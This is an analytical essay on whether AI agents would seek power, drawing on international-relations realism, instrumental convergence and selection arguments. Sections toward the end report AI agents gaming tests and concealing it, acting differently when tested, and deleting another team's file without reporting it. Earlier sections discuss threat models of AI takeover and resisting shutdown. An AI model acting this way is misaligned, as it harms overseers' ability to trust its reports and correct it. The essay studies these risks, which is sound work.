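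For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and the others then have a chance of 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will choose A, because A guarantees an outcome it is happy with and B gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose B, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 in B and 1/3 in A. So we can't say which position a self-interested agent would prefer until we know something about its goals.

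Nearly absolute power avoids this problem, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can get whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and trying to gain more power is often risky.

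*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that the classic arguments for AI takeover usually assume a single AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, the AI has to consider its chance of success, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how well it could do without trying to take over. There is much less work on cases where an AI would need the cooperation of other AIs.

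The structural argument applies only when an agent has rivals to fear. Those rivals give it a reason to arm itself even if its goals aren't ambitious. But they can also resist it, so the argument gives more support to the prediction that AI agents would arm themselves than to the prediction that one of them would take over.

The two arguments also involve somewhat different kinds of power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could have any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has it at another's expense. He accepts that power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. In the structural argument, power is competitive from the start, because an agent's safety depends on its strength relative to those who might attack it.

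### Thorstad's objection

Because Hendrycks uses instrumental convergence to support his survival premise, objections to it could weaken the structural argument as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often combine:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
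- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Each claim is much stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people sometimes pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly any want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fail, which doesn't show that the claim is false.

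One of these arguments is that people will build AIs with goals they did not intend. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some extent, but points out that an unintended goal need not be catastrophic. An AI might, for example, care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He thinks catastrophic errors are less likely in language models, because they understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is rather weak evidence about what a much more capable AI would do. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and report that leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

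Another argument, closer to the survival premise, rests on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states of its environment and receives rewards that depend on which state it is in. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. Under most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does better by keeping its options open, so it tends to avoid shutdown.

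Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there, so developers would have an easy way to make AIs harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. But in that case the number of states open to an agent is a poor predictor of what it will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

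He also questions what we can infer from "most" ways of assigning rewards. Someone could swap Thorstad's values around so that he preferred robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, developers don't choose an AI's values at random, even if their training methods are far from perfect.

The structural argument largely avoids Thorstad's main objection because it doesn't depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent could seek enough power to be safe without trying to disempower humanity, just as most states arm themselves without trying to rule the world. But his distinctions show a gap in the support for the survival premise. An agent can't achieve its goals if it is destroyed, which is an example of Goal Realization. The structural argument requires a fairly strong form of Goal Pursuit, since the agent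 must care enough about survival to spend resources and take risks to arm itself.

Thorstad's criticism of the shutdown theorem makes this gap harder to close, but it doesn't show that AI agents won't want to survive. It also wouldn't affect Hendrycks's suggestion about selection, which doesn't depend on what most possible agents would want. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental study of a language model, makes a similar judgement that philosophical criticisms of instrumental convergence change what researchers need to demonstrate but don't remove the concern.

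### A security game

The strength of an agent's wish to survive affects whether it should arm, as a simple game shows. Two actors each choose between restraint and arming, without knowing what the other will do. Each receives the following payoffs:

| Own choice | Other shows restraint | Other arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Arming | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the other actor shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, so p must be above two-thirds. If p is 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming is worth 2.6, so a rational actor arms. If both actors reason this way, each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. As in the Stag Hunt, neither wants to exploit the other, but doubt about the other's restraint is enough to make both arm.

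The calculation is the same for states and AI agents, but different facts determine the payoffs and the probability. The payoff of 0 is for being caught unarmed. For a state, this could mean conquest. For an AI agent it could mean deletion, but that may be a small loss if the agent doesn't mind being deleted or its owner can restore it from a copy. The threshold changes with this payoff:

| Payoff for being caught unarmed | Restraint is better if p is above |
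|---|---|
| −4 | 6/7 |
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 |

An authority that reliably protected victims would raise the payoff for being caught unarmed. If that payoff rose to 2, an actor would lose nothing by trusting the other, so any chance of mutual restraint would be worth taking. Governments and AI agents would also estimate the probability p from different evidence. A government can study a rival's history and armed forces, while an AI agent might be able to inspect another agent's code or might be dealing with a copy of itself.

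Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four language models play a harsher game. In each round the players chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The instructions ranked attacking alone above mutual peace, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so players had a reason to attack even if they trusted each other. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version:

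| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, told that there were ten rounds | 100% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round. OpenAI's GPT-5 justified one attack by saying it would guarantee avoiding the worst payoff, which is close to the realist argument for arming. In games with a known last round, some models reasoned that nothing could deter an attack in that round, so holding back in the round before was pointless, and so on back to the first round.

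These results suggest that language models respond to their surroundings roughly as the theory predicts, but the models differed greatly from one another. Across the four versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet, which had no wars in the basic version. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) similarly found that the same structural conditions in simulated nuclear crises led to very different outcomes depending on which models were playing. This is a problem for a theory that, as Hendrycks describes it, treats its actors as black boxes. Chupilkin's instructions also told the models which outcomes to prefer, so his experiment doesn't test whether an AI would value its own survival.

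A security dilemma could also arise between humans and an AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a period before an AI becomes superintelligent, when people might still be able to stop it. People would worry that the AI was about to become too strong for them, while the AI would expect them to switch it off. Each might then see an advantage in acting first, although both would be better off cooperating. The people who threaten the AI may also be the only authority that could protect it. This dilemma could arise even if there were only one AI in the world, so it doesn't require anarchy among AI agents.

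## Whether realist logic holds for any kind of actor

The argument that AI agents would seek power to be safe applies a theory about states to another kind of actor. John Mearsheimer allows this in a passage from *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, quoted in *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019). He holds that realism "merely requires anarchy", and that the units could just as well be tribes, gangs, cults or empires. Taken literally, this implies that AI agents will compete for power if they live under anarchy.

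Mearsheimer's evidence comes mostly from great powers. His 2026 article covers 226 years of competition, all of it among them. Other writers have compared states with people and firms, and have applied realist ideas to groups smaller than states. Their successes and failures are probably the best guide to what the theory requires besides anarchy.

### A general model of agents and power

Michael Poulshock, who teaches at Drexel University's law school, tried to restate realism so that it would apply to any agents at all. An agent in his model is a person or a group that acts as one. Its power is its ability to raise or lower the power of others. He starts from six postulates:

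1. An agent that helps another loses some power, but the other gains more than the helper spent.
2. An agent that attacks another also loses some power, and does more damage than the same effort spent on help would have done good.
3. Agents tend to lose power over time.
4. Agents want others to be weak, and prefer several weak rivals to one strong one.
5. Agents want more power for themselves.
6. Agents expect to go on dealing with one another.

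In Poulshock's simulations, one unit of power spent helping another agent gives that agent two units, and one unit spent on an attack destroys three. Each agent keeps 90% of its power in every round. Poulshock scores an agent by raising its power to the exponent 2.25 and dividing the result by the sum of the squares of every agent's power. An agent therefore scores higher when it is stronger and when its rivals are weaker.

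Suppose that A and B each have 10 units, so that each spends one. The rules then give these results after one round:

| A's choice | B's choice | A's power | B's power | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 11 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Attack | Help | 11 | 6 | 1.40 |
| Attack | Attack | 6 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Help | Attack | 6 | 11 | 0.36 |

A does better by attacking, whatever B does, although both would do better if both helped. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Retaliation doesn't remove the temptation to attack here. If A attacks first and both attack in every later round, B has nothing left after the third round. A has only about 6.7 units left, fewer than it started with, but its score has risen from 0.89 to about 1.6 because it no longer has a rival.

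With more agents, the model reproduces several patterns that realists describe. When three agents are equally strong, one of the best situations for each is to stay out while the other two fight, and the worst are those in which others attack it, sometimes as allies. Weak agents also have more reason to join forces when a stronger one is present. In one comparison, an alliance multiplied an agent's long-run score by 2.7 when all the agents were equal and by 4.7 when one of the others was stronger. Poulshock also finds that hierarchies tend to form, because a weak agent gains from paying tribute to a strong one, which then has a reason to protect the agent that pays it. He therefore expects a system without a dominant agent to be short-lived.

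Poulshock thinks the same processes should appear in a street gang, a slum or an online survival game wherever the conditions hold, though he doubts that they have ever held perfectly. But his model gives only limited support to Mearsheimer's claim. Mearsheimer starts with actors that want to survive and tries to show that anarchy leads them to want power, whereas Poulshock's agents want power and weak rivals from the start, so A is content to lose a third of its power as long as B is destroyed. We can use the model to work out what agents with these wishes would prefer, whatever they are made of, but not whether a new kind of agent would have these wishes.

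It also omits uncertainty, one of Mearsheimer's five assumptions. Poulshock's agents know how strong everyone is and what everyone is doing, which he admits is almost never true in politics. He has no rule for how agents choose their actions, and ranks situations by assuming that everyone will keep behaving as they do now. He picked the numbers for his simulations because they seemed to produce the behaviour he was looking for.

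### States compared to persons

Hobbes made the oldest of these comparisons in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a government would be in a state of war. Even those who wanted peace would have to be ready to fight, because they could not trust the rest. His example was kings, who face one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries.

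Yet Hobbes did not conclude that kings need a ruler above them. Kings who prepare for war also protect the work of their subjects, he wrote, so their freedom does not bring the misery that the same freedom brings to individuals. A farmer has little reason to plant a field that anyone may plunder, but he can still plant one when his king is on bad terms with neighbouring kings.

Grewal's *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* describes Hobbes as accepting the comparison between states and individuals for the problem of anarchy but not for its solution, a common government. It quotes a dilemma that Williams posed for anyone who takes the comparison literally. If states are just like Hobbes's individuals, they ought to set up a world government for the same reasons individuals set up governments. If states distrust each other too much to do so, then individuals could never have set up governments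 either. The natural way to resolve this is to accept that states and persons differ.

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, called this kind of reasoning the domestic analogy. *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* quotes his definition of it as the argument that because individuals must stand in awe of a common power to live in peace, states must too. Bull rejected it because he thought anarchy is much easier for states to bear. A person has to sleep and can die from a single blow, whereas a state can post guards day and night and usually survives a lost battle. States are also less equal. In Hobbes's state of nature, nobody is safe because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, but Luxembourg could not do the same to the United States. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* includes this inequality among the standard objections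 to the analogy. Finally, states are more self-sufficient. Someone living alone can hardly farm, build a house and keep watch at the same time, but a large state has people to do each.

Beitz (1999), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, a revised edition of a book from 1979, attacked the analogy for a different purpose. He wanted to refute the view that moral rules do not bind states, which its defenders based on Hobbes. In his account, the analogy requires four conditions:

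- States are the only actors in international relations.
- They are about equally powerful, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest.
- They can run their internal affairs independently of one another.
- They cannot count on each other to follow rules unless someone enforces them.

Beitz argued that the world of his day met none of these conditions. Multinational companies and networks of officials influenced what governments did. Nuclear weapons did not make states equal, since most states had none. A government that wanted full employment at home depended on the economic policies of others. And states mostly followed common rules on matters such as the post and diplomacy, without a police force to make them.

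Bull and Beitz agree about inequality but disagree about self-sufficiency. Bull thinks states can tolerate anarchy partly because they need each other less than persons do. Beitz thinks states need each other a great deal and so have good reasons to cooperate. Anarchy is the same in both accounts. They disagree about facts about states, and both arguments assume that the kind of unit matters.

### States compared to firms

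A realist who follows Kenneth Waltz can drop the comparison between states and persons. Tong points out in *State of nature versus states as firms* (2024) that Waltz barely uses the term "state of nature" in *Theory of International Politics*. Waltz modelled international politics on a market and wrote that states, "especially big ones, are like major corporations".

In a competitive market, each firm cuts its prices to keep its customers, and together the firms drive down everyone's profits, although none of them wanted this. Waltz thought that states similarly create a system that none of them designed but that constrains them all. The market analogy avoids some of the objections to the domestic analogy, since a market can put pressure on firms of very different sizes and on firms that depend on one another for supplies. Tong argues that it also better explains how the international system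 changes the states within it. A state that ignores a rival's better army may lose a war, just as a firm that ignores a rival's better methods may go bankrupt, so the survivors come to resemble each other.

But the comparison with firms depends on its own assumptions. Economists who explain prices this way treat a firm as a single decision-maker with clear boundaries that tries to make money, or at least to stay in business. They also assume that firms can fail. Waltz observed that many firms die but few states do, so competition probably weeds out badly run states much more slowly than badly run firms. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on how easily the units die and how quickly others replace them.

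### Ethnic groups in collapsing states

Realist ideas have worked rather better for groups within a state that is falling apart. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, studied the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. He described a problem of "emerging anarchy", in which ethnic and religious groups that had lived under one government suddenly had to protect themselves and decide whether their neighbours were dangerous.

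A security dilemma is especially severe when actors cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking works better than defending. Posen argues that a collapsing empire tends to produce both conditions.

New groups usually have few heavy weapons, so their military strength depends largely on how many people will fight and how firmly they stick together. A strong sense of national identity helps a group defend itself, but it would also help it attack. Its neighbours try to judge its intentions from history. That history is unreliable because the old regime suppressed or distorted the facts, families passed on stories that became exaggerated with retelling, and politicians now use those stories to win support. Each group therefore tends to assume the worst. It then stirs up its own national feeling for protection, which alarms the others.

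Geography can favour attack. When some members of a group live in villages surrounded by another group, their relatives elsewhere may believe that only a quick offensive can save them. Small armed bands can also drive unprotected civilians from their homes with simple weapons, and political leaders can deny having sent them. Some groups build a working state or seize an army depot before others do, and those that expect to lose this advantage have a reason to fight before they do.

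Posen does not treat anarchy alone as enough to cause war. When he wrote, Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims were at war, while Serbs and Slovenes had fought only briefly and Russians and Ukrainians were getting along fairly well. All of them had recently lost a common government, so he looked to the severity of the security dilemma in each place to explain the difference. Russia later attacked Ukraine, but similar collapses still had very different results at the time. Posen also makes an exception for groups that do not care whether they survive as independent units, although he expects competition as long as some groups do care.

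The theory fits these groups because they were like states in the ways it requires. They could kill one another, most people knew which group they belonged to, and no group could be sure what its neighbours would do. The theory fits some other state collapses less well. In Somalia, Siad Barre's regime arguably did more than clan hostility to destroy the state, so many people had reason to fear their government before they had reason to fear anarchy.

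### Anarchy without security dilemmas

Some societies, unlike Posen's groups, have never had a government. Donnelly (2012), in *The Elements of the Structures of International Systems*, used simple bands of hunter-gatherers as a counterexample to Waltz. These bands fully fit Waltz's description of an anarchic system, since they have no government, all do much the same things, and none is far stronger than the rest. Yet Donnelly finds that they have no security dilemmas or wars, do not try to gain more than their neighbours, and do not build up strength to balance against each other.

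Their way of life helps to explain this. Anthropologists describe some of these societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, as "immediate-return" because people eat food within a few days of finding or killing it and store very little. A band is usually a few dozen people who own little more than they can carry. Successful hunters have to share their meat, and nobody has the authority to give orders. Two people who quarrel can often settle the matter by living apart, since either can join another band, where they probably have relatives. Individuals sometimes kill each other, but this doesn't turn into war between bands.

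Donnelly concludes that the so-called effects of anarchy, where they occur, have some other cause. In *Anarchy*, a chapter of a later book, Donnelly (2023) adds that calling a system anarchic names one way in which it is not ordered. This tells us little about the system, just as hearing that people are unmarried tells us little about how they live. He also points out that great-power systems contain plenty of hierarchy, since great powers rank above lesser ones.

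Scholars disagree about how peaceful foragers have been. Lawrence Keeley's *War Before Civilization* argues that archaeologists had badly underestimated violence in prehistoric societies. If he is right, peaceful bands may be unusual. But even a few of them would refute the claim that anarchy by itself makes actors compete for power, though not the weaker claim that it usually does. If the weaker claim holds, we would still want to know what is different about the exceptions.

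Alexander Wendt argues that the effects of anarchy depend on what actors believe about one another. He is the best-known constructivist in international relations, a scholar who explains politics largely by shared ideas. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he remarked that American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. Actors with no government above them can still rely on each other for protection if they are friends, but enemies must rely on themselves. Beliefs about who is a friend or an enemy grow out of experience. If two actors begin by treating each other as threats, each gives the other reason to continue, and self-help becomes normal for both.

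Mearsheimer would answer that Canada can't be certain of American intentions decades from now. This is true, but Canada has not armed itself against an invasion from the south. A realist can explain this by the balance of power, since Canada could never win such a war. Wendt explains it by trust, and Canada's behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Wendt's view is easier to test on more evenly matched pairs of states. Britain and France, for instance, both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems to plan for an attack by the other. Here a realist has to argue that a common enemy or American protection keeps them friendly.

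### What a realist can reply

A realist can accept that forager bands are peaceful but deny that they are a counterexample to realism. Mearsheimer lists anarchy as one of five assumptions and says that none of them alone produces competition, so his remark that realism requires only anarchy must be shorthand. If another assumption fails for forager bands, his theory does not imply that they would compete.

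Foragers hunt with deadly weapons, so they can hurt each other. But a band is barely a separate unit and has little existence of its own to defend, because its members come and go and many have brothers or cousins in the bands they would have to fight. Neighbours also know each other well, so they are less uncertain about each other's intentions, and an attacker would find hardly any stored wealth to take.

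This reply seems to rescue the theory from Donnelly's example, but it gives up the claim that the kind of unit doesn't matter, because how separate the units are and how well they know each other are facts about the units and their relations. Also, if realists look for a missing assumption only after they have found a peaceful anarchy, no case could count against the theory. They need to check the assumptions first and then predict whether there will be competition.

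Mearsheimer has argued this way against Waltz. In *Reckless States and Realism*, he contends that Waltz's assumption that states often behave recklessly leads to a more competitive world than the one Waltz describes. A different assumption about states changes the prediction even though the anarchy is the same. Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Mearsheimer's own theory also depends on such an assumption, that states treat national survival as an absolute goal. He blames this on a neglect of economics. Snyder's objection about how highly Mearsheimer's states value security was similar.

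Showing that AI agents, or any other new units, live under anarchy therefore settles very little. They must also care about surviving, which Mearsheimer takes for granted in the case of states. Beyond that, anyone who applies the theory to them has to show three things:

- **The units are vulnerable.** They can do each other serious harm that the victim can't easily undo.
- **They are separate.** Each has a survival and interests of its own, and it is clear where one unit ends and the next begins.
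- **They are uncertain about one another.** No unit can reliably find out what the others intend, now or later.

Units can meet each of these conditions to varying degrees. States are vulnerable enough to arm themselves but, as Hobbes and Bull noticed, not so vulnerable that they must all submit to a world government.

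## Whether competition between companies produces power-seeking AI

A race between companies could cause a power struggle among AI agents if it leads companies to build and spread power-seeking AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most developed argument that it will. Hendrycks expects competition to shape AI much as natural selection shapes animals, so the AIs that spread furthest will be selfish, whatever their designers wanted.

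### From competing firms to selfish agents

Hendrycks starts with companies and militaries that use AI to beat their rivals. An organisation that refuses to use AI falls behind those that do. At first, people check the AIs' work carefully. After months without serious mistakes, they check less to save time. They also give the AIs vaguer goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire.

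Different organisations want different things, so there will be many kinds of AI. Hendrycks then applies three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: the individuals in a population have different traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions don't mention genes, so they can hold outside biology. Web browsers meet them. Google Chrome spread because people liked its features, and rivals imitated it. Internet Explorer grew slow and unreliable until Microsoft discontinued it. AI models also meet the conditions, since they differ from one another, developers build new models from old ones, and some models get far more use than others.

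Hendrycks thinks selfishness helps an AI model to spread, as accuracy and low cost do. By this he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others. The AI doesn't need a selfish intention, just as a cuckoo doesn't need one to lay its eggs in another bird's nest. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught, the second AI can break the law when doing so is profitable, so it will tend to do better. An AI that is hard to remove from a firm's daily work will also outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is.

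The argument changes its unit along the way:

| Step | Unit |
|---|---|
| Companies and militaries compete | Organisation |
| They adopt the most effective AIs and supervise them less | Organisation |
| AIs vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates | Model or product line |
| Selfish traits help AIs to spread | Product line, which spreads, and agent, which behaves selfishly |
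| The most influential AIs will be selfish | Agent |

A market spreads product lines, but the agents that might seek power are individual running copies, and what helps the product line may harm a copy. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that selfishness in his sense doesn't always involve seeking power or preserving oneself. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder still helps to spread the information it shares with its relatives. Similarly, a model might sell better if its copies let users switch them off without resisting. Selection would then work against self-preservation in each copy.

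### Breeders and blind selection

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds are gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich use this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that selfishness doesn't follow from the conditions alone. Breeders selected against aggression by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding. In the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed, selection usually favours animals that look after themselves.

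Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AIs undergo it, but his prediction of selfishness assumes that selection is blind. They regard today's AI systems as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, depending on what its breeders want. Some dog breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might want an AI that is good at killing.

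Competition between companies might unintentionally produce dangerous AI, but Boudry and Friederich reply that ruthless competition has made some technologies safer. An airline with a poor safety record loses passengers to its rivals. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

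But airlines had help from regulators, who could impose rules on all of them. Passengers also learn about crashes and want to avoid them. Someone who buys a deceptive AI may never discover the deception, or may benefit from it while it harms someone else. So the example of aviation is most reassuring about AI failures that are easy to see and hurt the buyer.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that developers don't fully understand how their models work, but answer that breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous, but they argue that this didn't make the selection blind. This is a fair answer as long as the breeder can recognise the bad trait, which may be harder with an AI because it could behave well only while it is being tested.

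### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeders. He argues that people who choose which AIs to build often have little real choice, because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive, so competition in effect makes the selection. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A careful developer can refuse to build selfish AI, but a less careful one may build it and take the customers. People may also come to depend on some AIs so heavily that they can't easily remove them. And if companies let AIs develop the next generation of AIs, people will have less say in what that generation is like.

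Competition limits which AIs developers can select, but that doesn't show that it rewards selfishness. Competitive pressure also forces airlines to be safe. Hendrycks therefore needs to explain why selfish AIs would win customers. His best reason is that people can't reliably detect them. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. An AI that could tell when it was being tested might similarly hide its faults, and tests would then favour AIs that hide their faults as well as those that have none.

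Boudry and Friederich find this circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness in order to survive must already be selfish. Natural selection could be responsible only if deception and selfishness built up over many generations of AI without the designers noticing and selecting against them. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

The charge of circularity seems right about an AI that schemes to survive, but deception can begin without a desire to survive. If developers reward a model whenever it appears to pass a test, they will sometimes reward it for faking the result. Selection could therefore make deception more common even if it is very rare at first, but the model might develop a habit of faking results rather than a desire for safety or power.

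Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that, under truly Darwinian conditions, selection over many generations would probably favour AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Those conditions would arise if AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such AIs would have "gone feral", like escaped farm animals. Even then, sufficiently intelligent AIs might direct their own evolution.

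Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want central and complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. They also warn that AIs could evolve faster than animals, because an AI can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry replies that such a scenario is further away than they suggest. Both sides think it matters a great deal who controls reproduction, so they disagree mostly about how easily people could lose that control.

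### The sign of one covariance

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments instead of building a model. He said any model should include two things. People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and they can reward AIs for good results, as an employer does with staff. If an AI stopped doing useful work altogether, people would stop investing in it, making it less likely to spread.

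The Price equation, which Hendrycks mentions but doesn't apply to an example, is a convenient place to start. It describes how the average level of a trait changes from one period to the next:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ × Δzᵢ)

For the deceptiveness of AI models, the symbols have these meanings:

- zᵢ is the deceptiveness of model i, from 0 (honest) to 1 (as deceptive as possible), and z̄ is the average over all copies in use.
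- wᵢ is the adoption rate of model i, meaning the number of copies in use next period for each copy in use now, and w̄ is the average adoption rate.
- Δzᵢ is how much the next version of model i differs from it in deceptiveness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if more deceptive models tend to have higher adoption rates and negative if they tend to have lower ones.
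- E means the average over all copies now in use.

Suppose three models are equally common, and each copies itself perfectly, so that every Δzᵢ is 0 and only the covariance matters. Buyers who notice deception avoid it, while buyers who don't notice prefer the deceptive models because their results look better:

| Deceptiveness | Adoption rate if buyers notice | Adoption rate if buyers don't notice |
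|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The average adoption rate is 1 in both cases, and average deceptiveness starts at 0.5. If buyers notice, the average of adoption rate times deceptiveness is (0 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.43. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.5, gives a covariance of about −0.07, so average deceptiveness falls by 0.07 in one period. If buyers don't notice, it rises by the same amount. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions equally well, so with perfect copying, Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether the covariance between adoption rate and deceptiveness is positive or negative.

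Real markets are probably between the two. With these numbers, average deceptiveness falls if buyers notice deception more than half the time. If a model lost twice as much when caught as it gained when undetected, average deceptiveness would fall if buyers noticed more than a third of the time.

Developers can also change the result through the last term of the equation. Suppose buyers never notice the deception, but the developer trains some of it away, so that each new version keeps only 80% of its predecessor's deceptiveness. The covariance still adds about 0.07, but retraining subtracts about 0.11, so average deceptiveness falls by nearly 0.05. This works only if the developer can find the deception that buyers miss and wants to remove it even though it helps sales.

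*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a much fuller model of a market, with bleak results. Each machine in the model divides its output between consumer goods and copies of itself. In the efficient economy, every machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods for people. A faulty machine that makes extra copies produces less for people but spreads faster.

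If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, the market can stop machines from copying themselves too much. The price of such a machine can fall to zero, so firms have no financial reason to give it enough electricity to multiply. But if buyers have only an imperfect signal of how many copies a machine has made, however accurate, efficient machines always lose in the end. A very small fault gives a machine a small advantage in spreading, but it changes the signal so little that the market's penalty is even smaller, so slightly faulty machines spread. The only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

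Ely and Szentes's model gives Hendrycks some of the support that Cowen found missing, since its firms want only profit and nobody in it wants more machines for their own sake. It also weakens the comparison with dogs, because buyers who judge products by results can still spread a harmful trait. But the model leaves out retraining. It assumes that people can unplug a machine but can't change its software, and that every machine puts its own code into the machines it builds. Real AI companies can change their AIs between versions, and governments can require them to. The result is more worrying for a future in which AIs build their successors with little supervision than for today's market.

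### Cheating in current models

Current AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating when it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly or crosses a boundary that it shouldn't. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

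OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so rates vary widely even within one company's products. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

These results clearly satisfy the condition of variation, but they don't show whether the covariance is positive or negative. Determining that requires comparing cheating rates with changes in how much people use each model. Even a clear correlation could mislead, because a model that rarely cheats may also be cheaper or more capable. Hendrycks adds in his appendix that the trait itself must be part of the reason some variants spread faster. So the most useful evidence would show how customers respond when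 they learn that an otherwise good model cheats.

Customers can respond only to cheating they know about. All five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). The institute looked for cheating with an automated monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions, and it warned that the monitor may have missed some cases. A business that sees only the finished work would probably notice less than the institute did.

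Some customers may not mind if an AI harms others while doing what they ask. Faisal reports a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. The person who gave the order got the space, so if they were choosing which AI to buy, the agent's behaviour might even count in its favour.

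Some pressures work in the other direction. Gray Swan wants its results to help businesses judge the risks of using particular models, and InternetUA notes that most public data on AI safety comes from the developers themselves. Independent ratings could expose cheating that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would reverse the effect in the example above, but these ratings are probably too new to have affected many purchases.

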